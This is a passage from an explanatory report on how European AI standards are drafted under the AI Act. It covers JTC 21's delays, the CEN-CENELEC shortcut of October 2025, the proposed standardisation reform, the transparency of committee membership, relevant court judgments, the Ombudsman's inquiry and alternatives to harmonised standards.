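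Middle-sized countries such as Britain, South Korea, Canada and Singapore do better to lead on only a few subjects. Britain's cybersecurity text became a European standard because the government had something useful to offer and concentrated on getting it adopted. Singapore has similar expertise in testing everyday AI products. Neither needs to lead on logging formats or vocabulary, where it would lose little by following.

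A small country with few AI developers should normally follow. It can still join ISO and vote on enquiry drafts, which takes a few days of reading and does not require a seat on SC 42. It should send an expert when a standard could fail in its language or affects an industry the country depends on. Iceland, for instance, has good reason to help develop a standard for testing language models, and could share the work with the Faroe Islands, whose language is closely related.

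## Whether standards bodies are quick, open and accountable enough

A country that sends experts to a standards committee, or simply adopts what it publishes, depends on the committee doing its job well. ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with long experience of agreeing on things like how strong a helmet must be. Under the AI Act, someone must also work out when hiring software interferes with a person's rights, and many people doubt that private bodies should do this.

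In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the law scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that standardisation is arguably "where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will occur". The Act's requirements are broad, so whoever supplies the detail decides much of what companies must do. They doubted that CEN and CENELEC knew enough about fundamental rights, and pointed out that the European Parliament has no binding veto over a harmonised standard.

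Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying, complained that AI standard-setting is "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies".

The European Commission answers that companies are the main users of these standards and have the technical knowledge to write them. It also reviews each text before giving it legal effect. This answer is persuasive for questions such as how many test cases a developer needs, but less so for how much harm is acceptable. Critics feared that JTC 21 would decide that second question itself. So far it has not, because its draft on risk management lets each company set its own limit, but this is unlikely to reassure critics of private rule-making.

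### Why the AI Act standards ran late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to a timeline in the files of the Council of the EU. That allowed 23 months for standards on ten subjects, although the Commission says a European standard takes six years to develop on average.

For most of those 23 months, JTC 21 had no final law to work from. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024, nine months before the deadline, and the Commission did not replace its request until the second quarter of 2025. The new deadline was August 2026, when the duties for high-risk systems were then due to begin, so even standards finished on time would have left companies no time to apply them.

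JTC 21 also had fewer existing standards to build on than most committees, since ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable and no earlier harmonised standard dealt with fundamental rights. In February 2025, officials found problems with how subjects were divided between drafts. These were hard to fix late, because moving a requirement from one draft to another means changing both.

However, the work has not been slow compared with the European system's own record. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the standard on quality management, less than 38 months after the first request. If the risk management standard appears in March 2027 as planned, it will have taken about 46 months. The standards were late mainly because lawmakers set a start date for the duties without allowing for the usual pace of the committees they relied on.

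### The shortcut of October 2025

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up development of the standards, hoping to have them available by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments". Any draft that national bodies approved at the public enquiry would also skip the formal vote.

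European rules already allowed a draft to skip that vote if it needed no technical changes. Under the new decision, JTC 21 would save any comments from the enquiry for the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

An equality body might notice during the enquiry that a draft on bias overlooks disabled applicants. JTC 21 would normally have a chance to correct the text before the formal vote. Under the shortcut, CEN publishes the text uncorrected if enough countries have voted yes. The Commission could then refuse to cite it, which would lose more time than the shortcut saved, or companies could rely on a faulty standard until the next version.

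CMS reports that critics thought using fewer drafters and compressing the steps would weaken the "core principle of consensus". Some drafters expected serious harm to standardisation. Others would now finish texts that members had spent years negotiating, and the experts most likely to be available for a small drafting group are those whose employers pay for many hours of committee work. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that they had consulted the groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, and that anyone could still comment at the enquiry stage.

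The option to skip the formal vote has produced little so far. JTC 21 still put EN 18286 to a formal vote. The enquiry had closed on 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith, so skipping the vote would have saved less than six months, and the drafters needed some of that time to deal with comments. ILNAS lists 18 documents that JTC 21 has published and 35 still in development, and the planned date for the risk management standard is already later than the boards' target.

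### From six years to four

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the 2012 one. The EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) reports that a Commission official at a hearing in March had called the reform a core element of the EU's plan for competitiveness.

The Commission expects the reform to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists the measures meant to achieve this:

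- clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests
- common specifications as a fallback
- wider use of technical specifications from outside the European bodies
- interim documents that companies could use to support conformity before the full standard is ready
- help from other standards organisations when work is urgent or highly specialised

The proposal also strengthens the duty of European and national bodies to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and adds transparency requirements. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal as a way to make standards work more accessible to open-source communities. She also discusses a new Chief Standardisation Officer and a new centre of excellence.

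Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December with two other associations, supports the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation of small firms.

The two aims can conflict, because answering each additional group that comments on a draft takes time. Interim documents may help more than deadlines, because a company could start work from a stable partial text while the committee debated the rest. These measures are unlikely to help JTC 21 much with its current drafts, because Parliament and the member states must first agree on the regulation, and four years is longer than the 38 months EN 18286 took.

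### Which requirements go out of date

Four years is also a long time in AI. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimated in November that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

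At that rate, the time horizon would double 20 times in six years and about 13 times in four. Twenty doublings would multiply it by a million, so the calculation is not useful as a forecast, but it does show that the proposed reform would not let standards keep pace with models. A shorter period gives a more realistic comparison. The Commission cited EN 18286 eleven and a half months after the enquiry on it opened. In that time, the time horizon would double just over three times, rising from one hour to nine.

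This kind of change quickly makes requirements outdated if they assume a particular level of ability, as published test questions do. A list of known attacks is incomplete as soon as someone invents another. Rules on human oversight can also fail, because an employee can approve every action of an agent that takes 20 actions in an hour, but not of one that takes thousands overnight.

Other requirements last much longer because they don't depend on how the model works. A company can still name the person responsible for a system, record which version a customer used and repeat its tests after each change. Limits on outcomes also last. The Dutch company's 90 per cent limit for applicants with career gaps means the same whether its hiring tool runs on a 2024 or 2030 model.

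Much of JTC 21's programme is of this lasting kind, so slow drafting harms it less than METR's figure might suggest. Speed matters more for frontier models and autonomous agents, whose risks depend heavily on what they can do. A standards body could put the lasting duties in the main text and keep the tests in a separate document that a smaller group revises every few months. In Europe this would work only if the Commission could review the revised tests as quickly, because its citations refer to dated editions.

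### Who sits in JTC 21

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, and the available counts disagree.

| Who counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory, by January 2025 | Its own research, without a public list to work from | 143 participants, more than half from companies or consultancies, 16 per cent from academia and 9 per cent from civil society |
| European Commission, January 2025 | The register of members, which does not show employers | More than 200 experts, with industry in the majority |
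| JTC 21's inclusiveness task group, from March 2025 | A questionnaire to members | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half |

The first two rows come from the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), and the third from the Commission's later reply to the Ombudsman.

The counts can be reconciled. More than half of 143 is at least 72 people. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 members, the Observatory would have missed 57. The corporate share of the whole committee could then be as low as 36 per cent if none of those 57 worked for companies or consultancies, or about 65 per cent if all of them did.

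The categories also differ. The Observatory grouped consultancies with companies, while a self-employed consultant answering the questionnaire could be an "independent", even if most of her income came from a large technology firm. Both methods are also biased, because an outsider finds people who mention their committee work in public and a questionnaire counts only those who answer it. The task group posted its results on a platform that only members can open, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered.

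Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of influence, because an engineer who drafts text every week and a professor who attends twice a year each count as one member. The Observatory also asked about a plenary meeting that JTC 21 held in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission replied that national bodies take turns to host and choose the venue, and that a university hosted the next meeting, in Bath. A venue is weak evidence of control, but the question would matter less if the public could see who attended.

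### Confidentiality and groups without a vote

CEN and CENELEC forbid participants to share working documents with outsiders. Under their code of conduct, participants also must not reveal who provided information in a meeting, or that person's employer, unless the official minutes include it or the person agrees. A trade union's expert may therefore be unable to tell the union's members which company opposed a clause on workers' rights.

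The bodies give the public some information. JTC 21 has a website, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports on European and international work, but it has to refer readers who want details of a draft to their national standards body. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. Anyone may also ask to join the work through a national body and so gain access to the minutes. This is a realistic option for an organisation with staff to spare, but hardly for a job applicant who wants to know how the rules on hiring software came about.

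Confidentiality may make engineers more willing to compromise, because competitors cannot quote them, and it protects the income national bodies earn from selling finished standards. These reasons are weaker for withholding a list of committee members' employers, since publishing it would not reduce sales. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's basic protocols, publishes its drafts and mailing lists and still attracts engineers from large companies.

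Groups that represent the public also lack votes. Countries vote on European drafts. Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 that can comment but not vote, including the trade union confederation ETUC, the consumer group ANEC and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. They can try to persuade national bodies one at a time, but few have members with the time to do this in 34 countries.

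A seat in the right working group may give an organization more influence than a vote, since the experts there settle most of the text by consensus. Small Business Standards convenes the group that wrote EN 18286, ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS, the environmental coalition, mostly follows the work without taking an active part. Such organizations had no part in the formal vote, so they lost more when the drafting moved to a smaller group than when the vote was skipped.

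The EU pays for much of this participation. In an average year it gives €1.65 million to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. These grants cover all their work on standards, including those for toys and lifts as well as AI. At the €70,000 salary that the Commission assumes for a compliance specialist, ETUC's grant would pay for about five people, with little left for travel. The Commission's evaluation found that grants cover most of these groups' costs, but those costs exclude any experts the groups could not afford to hire.

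Lack of information is an obstacle, as well as lack of money. In ECOS's *Annex III proposals for CEN CENELEC governance review* (2022), the four groups asked for better ways to find out about relevant projects, and for national bodies to seek out consumer, environmental, labour and small-business groups before starting new work. Their experts had repeatedly lacked access to the other standards that a draft cited, and without these a reader may not know what a clause requires. CEN and CENELEC gave the four European groups access to these documents in January 2022, and the groups wanted the same for their national counterparts.

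### Two judgments on standards as law

James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and damaged the building, and the company sued its supplier. A harmonised standard written by a private body covered this kind of rock, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret the standard.

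In October 2016 the Court ruled that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it. The Court stressed that the Commission requests the standard, subjects the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and checks the result. It added that the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the supplier had broken the contract.

The Commission responded by revising its template for requests, writing guidance for officials who check standards, and publishing citations in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. These changes made the Commission more accountable for what it approves, but also gave officials more reason to check for faults before citing a standard, and those checks take time.

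In the second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toys and on nickel in products such as jewellery. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that affects them.

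The same reasoning should apply to EN 18286 now that the Commission has cited it. A small company could ask the Commission for a copy instead of buying one from its national standards body. The October 2026 proposal would create public repositories where anyone could read harmonised standards for free.

Free access to standards could cause trouble between Europe and the international bodies. Adach suggests this when she lists its effect on the use of international standards among the problems behind the reform. ISO and IEC sell their documents, and a European standard may reproduce an ISO text word for word. If ISO and IEC became less willing to share their texts, Europe would have to write more of its own, and experts from China and the United States would lose one of their best ways to influence European standards.

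### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory used both judgments in a complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It complained about the Commission because the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN or CENELEC. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make consultants declare their interests and clients, open minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed using the rules for the expert groups that advise the Commission on new laws as a model.

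The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the case law was difficult to reconcile with the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it.

The Commission replied in February 2026. It accepted that it had to monitor the drafting in detail and check the results, but maintained that the technical content was a matter for the standards bodies. It gave several reasons for not requiring more openness:

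- Drafts, minutes and agendas have no legal effect, so the ruling on public access does not cover them.
- Releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.
- Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI companies from JTC 21.
- The platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them, so the Commission had no list of affiliations to release.

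The objection about conflicts of interest is a good reason not to copy the expert-group rules in full, but it does not justify withholding affiliations. Microsoft's engineers could keep their seats even if the public knew who employed them. The lack of a list is also a weak excuse, because the Commission could ask CEN and CENELEC to compile one.

In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work but that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to require more openness. The Court had ordered access to finished standards but had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. The Commission's reading is therefore possible, but no court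 has confirmed it.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, gave their texts a meaningful review and was working to increase civil society's participation (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she stressed that procedures for designing measures so important to EU law should be transparent. She made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get standards bodies to open up their procedures.

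The Commission could already use its next request for standards to require CEN and CENELEC to publish members' affiliations as well as report on participation. It also helps fund both bodies and could attach conditions to the money. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to do either, so the transparency rules in the October proposal may matter more if Parliament and the member states keep them.

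The decision gives the Observatory less than it asked for, but it leaves open the broader argument about private rule-making. Anjinho judged whether the Commission had carried out its duties properly under the present system, not the political question of whether lawmakers should have chosen that system for fundamental rights.

### Other ways to write the rules

Governments that find standards bodies too slow or too closed can use other routes, each with its own weaknesses.

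| Route | Who approves the text | Recent pace | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | National bodies, then the Commission | 38 months from request to adoption for EN 18286 | Presumption of conformity |
| Common specifications | The Commission, with a committee of member states | No plans for any under the AI Act in February 2026 | Presumption of conformity, and companies that depart from them must justify an equivalent solution |
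| Code of practice | Independent experts write it, and the Commission and member states assess it | About nine months for the EU's Code on general-purpose AI | Helps developers to show compliance, without a presumption |
| Technical specification | A standards body, under lighter rules | A few months for ETSI's text on AI cybersecurity, based on a British code | None by itself |
| A regulator's own rules | The regulator | About six months from public draft to final rules for China's labels on AI content | Can be binding |

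Common specifications do best on accountability, because public officials write them, governments vote on them and everyone can read them for free. But it is difficult to find enough experts to write them. About a dozen officials reviewed JTC 21's drafts in 2025, and writing the same texts from scratch would take far more people. Officials could start from JTC 21's unfinished work, but CEN and CENELEC hold rights in it. Kommerskollegium, the Swedish trade board, warns in *Common Specifications* that the copyright question is unresolved, and that extending common specifications to more laws before the wider reform could cause fragmentation. KAN, the German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation, says in *Omnibus packages* that it has also examined common specifications critically.

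Codes of practice are much faster to produce than formal standards, and the drafters of the EU's Code published several versions for comment. This speed suits frontier models, since a code can be revised within months of new evidence. But developers can decline to sign, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the large model providers had better access to the drafters than civil society did. Consumer groups also have fewer lawyers than companies like Google, whether they are negotiating a code or a standard.

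Regulators can act quickly and must usually answer to courts and ministers for the rules they write. They are the best choice when a rule depends on a political judgement, such as the largest acceptable gap between two groups of job applicants. Once they have set that limit, a standards body can work out how to measure the gap. In the EU, though, national supervisors could set different limits for the same product, so the EU itself would have to set the rule.

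Technical specifications are most useful for methods that will need frequent revision. At present a company that follows one gains no presumption of conformity, but the interim documents in the October proposal could give such texts some legal value. Interim documents would have less agreement behind them than a full standard, so lawmakers should give them an expiry date. Otherwise a committee under pressure might publish one and never finish the standard meant to replace it.
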